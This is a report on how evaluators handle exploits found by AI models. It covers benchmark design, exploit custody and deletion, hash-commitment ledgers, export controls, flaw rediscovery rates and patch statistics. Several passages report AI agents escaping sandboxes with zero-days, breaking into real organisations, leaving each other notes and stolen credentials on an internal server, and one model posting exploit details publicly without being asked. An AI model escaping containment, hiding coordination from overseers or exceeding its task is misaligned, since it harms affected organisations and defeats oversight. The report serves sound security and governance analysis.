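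As Cheng and colleagues note, a proof of concept doesn't show that an attacker could do any harm with the flaw. Tests that stop at a proof of concept can also miss large differences between models. Mythos Preview reproduced 83 per cent of CyberGym's flaws and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67 per cent, while on the Firefox 147 test Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 2. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to it, and an evaluator who had stopped at crashes would have seen little sign of that ability. OpenAI also couldn't use such a test to show that a model meets its "Critical" condition on zero-days, because that condition requires working exploits.

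### Real flaws in prepared targets

The main objection to this view is that tests on prepared targets can still uncover zero-days, as CyberGym's did. There, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed even the patched versions of the software. Wang and colleagues ran all 759 on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes, they identified nine zero-days, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

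The team then deliberately searched for zero-days in the current versions of 431 projects and found 25 more. They reported all 34 to the maintainers and said they would withhold the crashing inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. Although the team had chosen only patched flaws, they ended up with a disclosure policy much like Anthropic's or Google's.

Something similar happened at the AI Cyber Challenge. At the semifinal in August 2024, the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in the database SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). The bug was disclosed under SQLite3's own reporting guidelines. At the final a year later, seven systems worked for almost six days and found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, 6 in C code and 12 in Java, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The maintainers had found and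 patched one of the 18 at around the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects. Their figure is probably better because they had the full competition database.

Kudu Dynamics, a company that worked on the contest, coordinated disclosure of the flaws from the final with OSTIF, a non-profit that supports open-source security, and the security firm ADALogics. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, DARPA gave only totals for the real flaws and withheld further details until disclosure was complete. However, four of the seven teams released their systems publicly on the day DARPA announced the results, while disclosure was still under way. Every team had found at least one real flaw, and anyone who could pay for the computing could have run one of the released systems on the same projects. Withholding the details of a flaw protects users less when the tool that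 found it is freely available.

These finds were less surprising than CyberGym's. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated patching, notes that teams could earn points for finding real flaws, and that eight of the challenges had no planted flaws and existed only for finding real ones. But the organisers also found a few zero-days while building the challenges, so even preparing a safe test can uncover flaws to report.

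In *ExploitGym*, the model proves that it has broken in by retrieving a secret. Mythos Preview did this 226 times, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one supplied. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw in 90 of its 210 successes. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Many of these flaws are probably old and already fixed, because the targets are out of date, but the evaluator has to check each one.

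That check is easy to miss because the secret looks the same whichever flaw the model used. *ExploitGym* has another AI agent read the record of each successful run and judge whether the model used the supplied flaw. Human experts labelled 58 runs to test two such judges. One, based on GPT-5.5, agreed with the experts every time. The other, based on Opus 4.6, was the only judge used for Mythos Preview's runs. It made two mistakes, both times accepting an unrelated flaw as the supplied one. Such an error barely changes a score, but it could lead an evaluator to record a working zero-day exploit as a routine success. Running every exploit against the latest version of the software, as CyberGym's team did with its crashes, would be a safer way to catch zero-days.

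An evaluator who uses only old or planted flaws still runs the agent on current containers and network filters, which can also contain unknown flaws. OpenAI's agents got past such restrictions with zero-days in July 2026. In an earlier behavioural test, a version of Mythos Preview was told to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It wrote a multi-step exploit to get broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the exploit used any unknown flaws. Careful configuration helps. When outside testers put an early version of the model in a fully patched and properly configured sandbox, it found no new way out.

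## Who holds the exploit code, and for how long

Even a carefully designed test may leave an evaluator with a working exploit for software that people use. The evaluator then has to decide how long to keep the code. The earliest sensible time to destroy it is when the vendor has reproduced the flaw, because the vendor can then write a patch without the exploit.

### Destroying the exploit or keeping it

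Destroying an exploit early ensures that nobody can steal it or demand a copy. One reason to keep it is to check the patch, since vendors do release incomplete ones. CyberGym reports finding 18 incomplete patches, but with inputs that only crashed the program. Mozilla's engineers also worked from small crashing files. The need to check patches is therefore mostly a reason to keep the proof of concept, which is usually much less dangerous to lose than a working exploit.

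An evaluator may also want to repeat the test on a later model. This requires the same software and instructions, but not the old exploit, and a new model that could read the old exploit would have an unfair advantage.

The best reason to keep an exploit is to prove the result. In *ExploitGym*, human experts could correct the AI judge's two mistakes only because the records still existed. First judgements about severity can also be wrong. OpenAI says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found flaws in an OpenAI product and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI later combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the resulting exploit chain worked about half the time. If CAISI had thrown its material away after the first judgement, it might have falsely reassured OpenAI.

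Destroying an exploit protects an evaluator less if others could write it again. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning. The model also wrote an exploit combining several known Linux flaws in less than a day, for under $2,000. Deletion is therefore easier to accept, because the evaluator can replace the exploit fairly cheaply, but a thief with a similar model and a copy of the bug report could also recreate it.

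Deletion also achieves less once a patch is public. The security company Calif used Claude to find a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, and reported it to the vendor, F5. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), F5 released the fix on 24 March 2026. On the same day, an AI tool that monitors public code changes used the fix to produce a crashing proof of concept, without needing Calif's. Turning a crash into a working exploit takes more effort, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that its own exploit will remain the only one for long.

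Destroying the exploit is therefore most useful before the patch, when the evaluator can usually work with less dangerous material. The table shows one workable schedule for the three-flaw chain, in which the browser patches arrive on day 30 and the kernel patch on day 85.

| Material | Why keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| The full exploit chain | To confirm the test result | When a second tester has confirmed the result and both vendors have reproduced their flaws |
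| Crashing inputs for the browser flaws | To check the browser patches | After the patches pass, soon after day 30 |
| Crashing input for the kernel flaw | To check the kernel patch | After the patch passes, soon after day 85 |
| Transcript of the run | To review what the agent did | After a fixed review period, with the exploit code removed much earlier |
| Written report | To show later what the model found | No need to delete it after publication |

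If a vendor never answers, nobody outside the evaluator has reproduced the flaw. The evaluator could then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to reproduce it, rather than keep a working exploit chain for years while waiting for the vendor.

### Where copies remain

Deleting the finished exploit seldom gets rid of it, because a test leaves copies or usable fragments in several places:

- **Transcripts.** An agent writes an exploit in pieces and prints its attempts as it goes, so the record of the run usually contains most of the code. These records pile up quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs.
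- **Logs and shared services.** In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that was only supposed to supply software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that agents later used it to share commands, results and stolen credentials. Wiping the test machines would not have removed any of that.
- **Contractors' machines.** Anthropic sends findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one and write the report. Some of its tests also run on Irregular's systems.
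- **Vendors' tickets.** A vendor's bug tracker keeps whatever the evaluator attached. OpenAI may send a proof of concept together with a Docker image, a packaged copy of the software set up to reproduce the flaw. The accidental release of Lyra Rebane's Chromium report showed that a tracker can leak exploit code years later.
- **Other users of the model.** Organisations with access to Mythos Preview can produce exploits of their own. They include the Pentagon, which has used the model to find and patch flaws across the US government, according to The Next Web.
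- **Training data.** Developers train new models partly on records of what earlier models did. If those records include an exploit, the new model may be able to reproduce it, and nobody can delete one exploit from a trained model as they would delete a file.

Training data is easy to overlook because the people who run the tests may not choose it. Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when it attacked old Linux flaws, so a model can retain such material. An exploit in the training data would also spoil any later test that used the same flaw. Evaluators can prevent both problems by marking test records when they create them and excluding those records from training.

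Deleting everything would be a mistake, though. Anthropic searched old transcripts and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in one case as early as April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed, and without the transcripts probably nobody would have told them.

An evaluator can get rid of an exploit and keep the rest of the transcript by encrypting the exploit code separately, then destroying the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. It only works if the evaluator encrypts the code before anyone copies it, and it doesn't affect copies that a contractor or vendor already has.

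### What developers have published about storage

Developers have published far more about when they disclose flaws than about how they store exploits. Anthropic's disclosure policy of March 2026 covers deadlines, human review and the pace of reports, but has no rules on where the company keeps exploit code, who may open it or when the company deletes it. On the card for one published finding, Anthropic asks readers to email if they need a reproducer (an input that triggers the flaw), which suggests it keeps at least some reproducers after publication.

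OpenAI's policy goes a little further by handling reports through a mailing list that only certain staff can read and having a security program manager keep records of them. The policy sets no date for deleting a proof of concept and does not mention the agents' working files, where the more dangerous code is likely to be.

The most specific public statement about custody concerns a model rather than exploit code. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage and had closed it to researchers. It could treat exploits the same way. Anthropic says the tests in its July review ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't determine who can read the agent's output.

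AI developers are also software vendors, and their terms for people who report flaws leave the finder little control over how the report is used. Anthropic's bug bounty asks for a working proof of concept with each report, and the finder gives Anthropic full rights to use the report, including the right to share details with third parties as needed to fix the flaw. These terms are reasonable because a company may need a supplier's help with the fix. But an evaluator that accepts similar terms from a browser vendor can't later insist that the vendor destroy its copy.

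UK AISI, CAISI and contractors such as Irregular usually test a model under an agreement with its developer, and that agreement should set the storage rules. It should name the people who may open an exploit and the machines that may hold it, and set a deletion date that also applies to backups. It should also assign responsibility for warning the vendor if the code is lost. Unwritten assumptions can go badly wrong, as in the July incidents, when Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood whether the test machines had internet access and neither noticed for months.

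### Proving a result with a hash

An evaluator that keeps an exploit secret, or destroys it, still has to persuade outsiders that it existed. Anthropic does this with hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If the function is sound, there is no practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file with the same string.

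Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, written as 128 characters. Its public ledger works as follows:

1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a document with a fixed layout. The document names the project, the type of flaw and its location, and includes the severity ratings, the technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Any field that is unknown, or that Anthropic leaves out, contains the word "null".
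2. The document doesn't contain the proof of concept. It contains a hash of that file, made with an older function, SHA-256.
3. Anthropic calculates the SHA-3-512 hash of the whole document and lists it in the ledger with a date. Until it has told the maintainer, it publishes nothing else about the finding.
4. After sending the report, it adds the severity ratings, the date of discovery and the current status.
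5. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document itself.
6. Anyone can then calculate the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If the two match, Anthropic has not changed the details since it published the hash.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, while Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings. The ledger also includes findings that Anthropic had yet to report and entries that it had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If hashes could be removed, a dishonest company could publish thousands of guesses, reveal the correct ones and quietly delete the rest.

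A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file behind it could even be empty. It also doesn't show that Anthropic found the flaw first. Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found 245 withdrawn entries in August, compared with 202 fixed ones, and cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figures on how many findings are real. Some of those withdrawals may be harmless, since Anthropic withdraws an entry and creates a new one whenever it edits the details. But when Anthropic shows only the hash and the date, an outsider can't tell whether it withdrew an entry to correct a spelling or because the finding was a false alarm.

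The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. A reader who wants independent proof needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved. Anthropic could solve this by also posting each new batch of hashes to a timestamping service it doesn't control.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), the public card for a flaw in a data-compression library, shows how little the document behind a hash commitment can contain. Anthropic's records date the hash to 9 April, 13 days after the maintainers released a patch. The document has "null" for the location, technical details, reproduction steps and proof of concept, which leaves essentially a title and one sentence describing the mistake. An outside firm, Trail of Bits, confirmed the flaw, and its confirmation is much better evidence than the hash.

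#### Why short text needs a random value

A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess its contents. Suppose an evaluator hashed just the name of the project and the type of flaw. With 680 projects and 50 types, there are 34,000 possible documents, and a laptop could hash them all in under a second. An attacker could then compare the results with the ledger to learn which projects had unpatched flaws, and of what type.

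The standard remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. An attacker then has to guess the number too, and a 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The evaluator keeps the number secret until publishing it with the document, so that readers can check the hash.

The fields that Anthropic lists for its ledger do not include a random number. Its documents are still hard to guess, because an attacker would need the exact wording of the title and description, an eight-character identifier, and the time of creation to the second. If each character of the identifier is chosen at random from 32, there are about a trillion identifiers, and about 10¹⁷ combinations of identifier and time for a single day. That is probably enough for documents with a paragraph or more of technical detail. The safety margin is smaller for a document as short as the c-blosc2 entry,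 and adding a random number would take almost no effort.

#### Hashing an exploit that will be destroyed

Hash commitments can conflict with early deletion. When Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview's results in April, their appendix listed 15 hashes, seven for written reports and eight for exploits or proofs of concept, including two exploit chains against web browsers. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the underlying files within 135 days of reporting each flaw. To keep that promise, Anthropic has to store every file unaltered, because changing even one character would give a different hash.

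The later ledger avoids this problem. Since each document contains only a hash of the proof of concept, Anthropic can delete the code and still publish a document that matches the ledger. A vendor that has kept its copy of the code can confirm that it matches the hash. An evaluator that plans to destroy its exploits should use this design and have a second tester sign a statement that each exploit worked. Readers can then use the hash to check that nobody has altered the statement, though they still have to trust the tester.

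### When custody fails

The worst known loss of exploit code happened at the NSA. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools in August 2016, and in April 2017 it released several exploits for Microsoft Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, could take over a computer across a network without any action by its user. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years.

Microsoft had released a patch a month before that leak, reportedly because the NSA had warned it after learning of the theft, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The following month, the NotPetya attack combined EternalBlue with other methods. The US government later put the damage from NotPetya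 at about $10 billion.

All of this happened after the patch, so an evaluator should keep guarding an exploit after the vendor fixes the flaw. The NSA's warning also depended on knowing what the thieves had taken. An evaluator that produces hundreds of exploits needs an inventory to warn the right vendors within hours of a theft. The inventory needs only descriptions and hashes, so the evaluator can keep it after deleting the code.

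Someone who gains unrestricted access to an AI model may not need to steal stored exploits, because they can ask the model for new ones. An evaluator therefore has to guard access to the model as closely as it guards the exploits. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* states that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. It doesn't identify the group or explain what the group did with the model. Nothing suggests that the group obtained Anthropic's stored exploits.

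#### The 2026 evaluation incidents

In July 2026, evaluators at OpenAI lost custody of exploits in a different way. The agents they were testing produced exploits, used them on real systems and shared what they had learned before staff understood what was happening. The agents were attempting *ExploitGym*, a test built on old flaws, but they escaped using zero-days in Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

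Agents first used one of the new flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product, on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that somebody had taken control of the server, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* quotes JFrog as saying that OpenAI had disclosed the flaws "responsibly and immediately". JFrog credited OpenAI's models with nine previously unknown flaws and has patched them all. "Immediately" is fair counting from when OpenAI's responders understood the problem, but by then the agents had been using a zero-day for more than a week.

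Hugging Face waited longer to hear from OpenAI. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents began using another unknown Artifactory flaw to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and published a notice on 21 July. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

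In the three incidents that Anthropic found, its models used basic techniques, no complex flaws and, as far as Anthropic's account shows, no zero-days. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Even so, one model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

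Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the organisations on Monday 27 July, and three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. It also notified the public registry that had hosted the package. An evaluator should be able to contact affected companies on a Saturday, because a weekend is a long time for a company not to know that somebody else has its passwords. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta had also said its model hacked a real system during testing.

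After incidents like these, the transcripts contain other people's secrets as well as exploit code. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. It was also discussing an outside review in which METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, would see all the transcripts. Such a review is valuable, but METR would then hold sensitive records too. Under the terms of the review, the affected organisations should be able to learn who has their data and when the reviewers will delete it.

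### Sending an exploit abroad

An evaluator that reports a flaw to a foreign vendor may be exporting controlled technology. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, including the United States, Britain and most of the European Union, coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to those controls, defined as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. A working exploit can easily meet this definition, but a proof of concept that only causes a crash usually doesn't.

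The controls cover the tools used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. A finished exploit may therefore fall outside the controls even though a detailed explanation of how to build one is covered. It is less clear how the rules apply to the agents used in these tests. A general-purpose model is not specially designed to write exploits, but a system an evaluator has built around the model for that purpose might count as a controlled tool.

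When the United States proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they would need licences for routine bug reports. The US went back to the other members, and in 2017 they agreed to exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Disclosure here means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed.

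The US rules took effect in March 2022 and include the same exemption for disclosure. They also created a broader exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which allows many other transfers without a licence. This exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or most government recipients in countries that the United States treats as security risks, including China and Russia. Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will attack systems without the owner's permission. The exemption for disclosure does not override sanctions.

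In the three-flaw example, suppose the evaluator is American and the kernel vendor is Japanese. The evaluator can explain the kernel flaw to the vendor under the disclosure exemption. It can probably also share the details with a Japanese coordination centre, because the centre helps get the flaw fixed.

Sending the full chain to a foreign institute such as UK AISI so that it can repeat the test is not disclosure in this sense, because the institute isn't responsible for fixing the browser or the operating system. An American evaluator could generally rely on the broader exception, because Britain is not on the restricted lists. It would normally need a licence to send the same material to a state institute in China. A British evaluator sending its work to CAISI would have to rely on a permission in British law, because the US exception covers only exports under US rules.

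Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the building. The broader exception covers many such cases, but an evaluator with an international team should check that it applies before giving everyone access to the exploit store.

Evaluators can reduce licensing problems by sending less material. The vendor can usually start on a fix with a description and a crashing input, which are also the materials least likely to need a licence. Publishing the whole exploit could also avoid the licensing question, because US controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, but it would be far more dangerous than sending the exploit to one foreign institute.

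## How long a flaw can safely stay secret

Anyone who keeps an unpatched flaw secret, whether for 30 days or ten years, risks somebody else finding it. If rediscovery is rare, vendors can take longer to patch and governments endanger few people by keeping a flaw secret, but if it is common, even 90 days is a long wait. The safe period also depends on how fast vendors patch and how often attackers use a flaw once it is public. Figures exist for all three, but the two main studies of rediscovery date from 2017, long before AI models could find flaws in bulk.

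### Two studies from 2017

Researchers rarely get to examine flaws that somebody is keeping secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the US research organisation RAND, uses data on 207 exploits from a group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half relied on flaws that were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

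*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* measures rediscovery by modelling an organisation that checks its stockpile at regular intervals and discards every exploit whose flaw someone else has made public. The median share discarded was 5.76 per cent with yearly checks and 0.87 per cent with checks every 90 days. Over the full 14 years of data, others had disclosed about 40 per cent of the flaws. The yearly shares had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so the share discarded in a bad year could be much higher than the median.

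The headline figure of 5.7 per cent a year is the lower, more reassuring of two rates that can be drawn from the study's data. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status lasted an average of 6.9 years before somebody else disclosed the flaw, and that a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the headline figure. The gap probably arises because the yearly shares behind the lower figure also count exploits of unknown status and flaws that disappeared when the vendor rewrote its code.

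Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead searched vendors' bug records for flaws that two or more separate parties had reported. Of the 2,679 flaws they examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7 per cent) had duplicates. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, Google's phone operating system. It was 3.5 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL, but based on only two flaws out of 57.

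Many people still quote a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year, which comes from the first version of the paper by Herr and colleagues, released in July. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA from the July abstract, which had suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might explain up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They conceded that nobody outside government knew enough about those flaws to say so. The October revision gives the 12.7 per cent figure.

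Even the corrected figure is probably too low for ordinary bugs. Once a vendor releases a patch, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries leave no record. Some projects also fail to record duplicates. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. Less severe bugs also seem to have more duplicates. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next level down.

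Neither study observes attackers directly. The second finder in a vendor's records chose to report the flaw, and may even work for the vendor. RAND's data record when a flaw became public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy mostly worry about foreign agencies that find a flaw and tell nobody. Finders who stay silent could rediscover flaws at a higher or lower rate than either study suggests.

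An evaluator's working exploit chain is closer to BUSBY's stock, because exploit developers had selected those flaws for their usefulness to attackers. A batch of several hundred crashes is closer to the contents of a vendor's bug tracker. The lower rate may therefore suit the three-flaw chain, while the higher rate suits most of what evaluators report.

Neither study suggests that people find severe flaws sooner. The Intercept (2017) noted that severe flaws in RAND's data were no more likely than minor ones to get a quick fix, and Bugcrowd's figures suggest that people find severe flaws later. This supports Project Zero's decision to ignore severity when it sets a deadline. Anthropic will give vendors less time for severe flaws from January 2027, which makes sense only because those flaws do more damage once found.

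### From a yearly rate to a 90-day risk

To compare a yearly rate with a deadline, let *r* be the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year and *t* the number of days it stays secret. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that nobody finds the flaw in *t* days. For 100 flaws that people find independently of each other, the chance that nobody finds any of them in *t* days is that part raised to the power of 100.

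| Yearly rate | Basis | One flaw, 30 days | One flaw, 90 days | At least one of 100 flaws, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Secret exploits, yearly checks | 0.5% | 1.4% | 76% |
| 12.7% | Bug reports, all four programs | 1.1% | 3.3% | 96% |
| 13.5% | Secret exploits, from the average life | 1.2% | 3.5% | 97% |
| 20% | Top of the withdrawn range | 1.8% | 5.4% | Over 99% |

On any of these rates, the risk that somebody else finds a single flaw within 90 days is small, but somebody will probably find at least one of an evaluator's 100 flaws before the deadline. A policy that is reasonable for a researcher who reports a few flaws a year can therefore be too relaxed for a company that reports thousands.

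The same arithmetic applies to governments. If an agency kept 50 flaws secret for a year, even the lowest rate would give a 95 per cent chance that somebody else disclosed at least one. On average, others would disclose about three. Ablon and Bogart still thought their results could support keeping flaws secret. Low overlap might mean that flaws are hard to find, so a secret is fairly safe. Or it might mean that software contains so many flaws that fixing one protects people very little, because an attacker can use another. They also gave the opposing argument that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw is too high if the damage could be severe.

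The formula's weakest assumption is that the risk stays constant. Herr and colleagues found that rediscovery within three months was 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. Applied to their overall rates, the formula gives only 2.8 and 5.9 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. Missing records after a patch can't explain this, because they lower only the later counts. RAND's 90-day figure of 0.87 per cent is below the formula's 1.4 per cent, but it is a median across periods, many of which had few or no rediscoveries. For widely studied software, an evaluator should plan on the measured three-month rates.

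Because the risk peaks early, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 would remove less than a third of it on these figures, compared with two-thirds if the risk were constant. After one month, Chrome had reached 6.9 per cent and Android 13.9 per cent, roughly 70 per cent of their three-month totals. The shorter deadline would remove somewhat more of the risk for flaws still unpatched after a month, because the later counts are too low. It would still do little about the most dangerous weeks, and an evaluator can do more by reporting quickly and sending something the vendor can act on at once.

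### When everyone uses the same model

The figure for 100 flaws assumes that each is found independently of the others, which was never quite true. Herr and colleagues gave the example of two well-known researchers who published flaws they had found in Microsoft's malware scanner, from which anyone watching could have learned that it was a good place to look. Project Zero's early notices could have a similar effect.

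AI models weaken the assumption much further. Human researchers have different training, habits and tastes. Ablon and Bogart thought such differences might partly explain the low rate they found, since people who build exploits in private often use different techniques from those who report bugs. They also warned that researchers who searched in the same way could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Two people who give the same model the same code come close to searching in the same way. In the Firefox 147 test, Mythos Preview kept using the same two flaws across separate runs, although choosing among supplied flaws is easier than finding new ones.

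Suppose an evaluator holds 100 flaws, each with a 5.4 per cent chance of rediscovery in 90 days. On average, others will find about five of them. If the discoveries are independent, others will almost certainly find a few and miss most. At the other extreme, one attacker with the same model might find either all 100 or none, with a 5.4 per cent chance of finding them all. So when finders tend to discover the same flaws, the table's last column overstates the chance that at least one is rediscovered, and it doesn't show the possibility that all of them are rediscovered together.

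The rate will also jump when a comparable model becomes available. The old yearly rates may be a fair guide while only one developer has a model that can find the kernel flaw. But if a rival releases an equally capable model on day 60, and there is a one-in-four chance that somebody uses it to find the same flaw by day 90, the risk for the whole period rises from 1.4 per cent to about 26 per cent. The one-in-four figure is invented, but the jump is realistic because OpenAI was describing results similar to Mythos Preview's within five months of Anthropic's announcement.

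Attackers are also using models to search for flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had found the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in their own code probably interfered.

Some counts from 2026 give a hint of how much overlap there already is. For example, 11 of 97 OSS Scanner findings were duplicates, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases mix human finders with AI models, and they don't show how often two different models would find the same flaw. Anthropic could help by publishing how many of its valid findings were bugs that somebody had already reported, a number its dashboard doesn't give separately.

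If models do overlap heavily, the case for telling vendors quickly is stronger than it would otherwise be, relative to keeping flaws secret for years. The overlap could also give governments a practical test. Before deciding to keep the kernel flaw, an agency could run the best publicly available models on the kernel a few hundred times. If any of them found the flaw, the agency would have to assume other people could find it too. If none did, the agency would know only that the flaw was safe from that generation of models, so it would have to repeat the test whenever a better model appeared.

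### How fast vendors patch

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had collected 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as valid. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches. Since 22 May, the number of reports had more than tripled, and known patches had increased more than sixfold.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
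|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a known patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day.

The patched share is only 12 per cent partly because many of the reports are recent, so it does not mean that maintainers ignore the other 88 per cent of real flaws. A flaw reported on 31 October counts as unpatched on 2 November, however diligent the maintainer is. A company that keeps sending more reports will therefore show a low share even if every project fixes its flaws within two months.

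Recent reports can't account for all of the shortfall, however. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports, or 61 per cent, would still have no known patch after more than five months. The real figure must be higher, because maintainers have surely patched some flaws reported since then.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory, or change the code without replying to the finder, and Anthropic can only count the fixes it learns about. The number of advisories doesn't show how many fixes it missed. There were 733 advisories in November, more than the number of patches, because one finding can have two advisories and projects can issue an advisory before the fix is ready. Some reports also need no patch. Most of Anthropic's reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms.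 A maintainer may also reasonably decide not to fix a confirmed bug, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

Anthropic's figures would be more informative if it followed each month's reports separately and published how many had a fix after 30, 60 and 90 days. RAND's researchers had the same difficulty with exploits that were still secret when their data ended, and used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard statistical method that accounts for cases still open. Anthropic has the dates needed to do this for patches, and could show confirmed and unreviewed reports separately.

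People can use the current numbers to argue either for deadlines or for letting vendors set the pace. A supporter of deadlines would contrast Anthropic's unenforced deadlines and low share of known fixes with Project Zero's median of 42 days. But that median leaves out flaws that are still open, and Project Zero sends far fewer reports, many of them to companies with paid security staff. A supporter of letting vendors set the pace would attribute the low share of known fixes to the volume of reports rather than a lack of pressure.

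Money and staff clearly affect how many flaws a vendor can fix. The Next Web (2026) reported that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft's fixed a record 622. Large vendors can evidently produce many more patches when they have to, though these totals don't show how long customers waited for each one. Reports to open-source projects averaged between seven and eight per project, which many teams could manage over several months. But a few projects probably received hundreds of reports and many only one or two, so a limit on reports to each project would be more useful than a longer deadline for everyone.

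Many flaws also go unreported to vendors for a long time. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic counts only 1,862 reports sent after such a review. As many as 4,147 confirmed flaws may therefore still have been waiting, although Anthropic may have reported some of them directly. If all of them were waiting, others would find about 60 in 90 days at RAND's lower rate, and nearly 400 at the rate measured for Chrome. A deadline that starts with the report doesn't limit this wait, and vendors can't fix flaws they don't know about. The backlog is a good argument for the fourth view, since an evaluator that only wants to measure a model has little reason to produce more live flaws than anyone can report.

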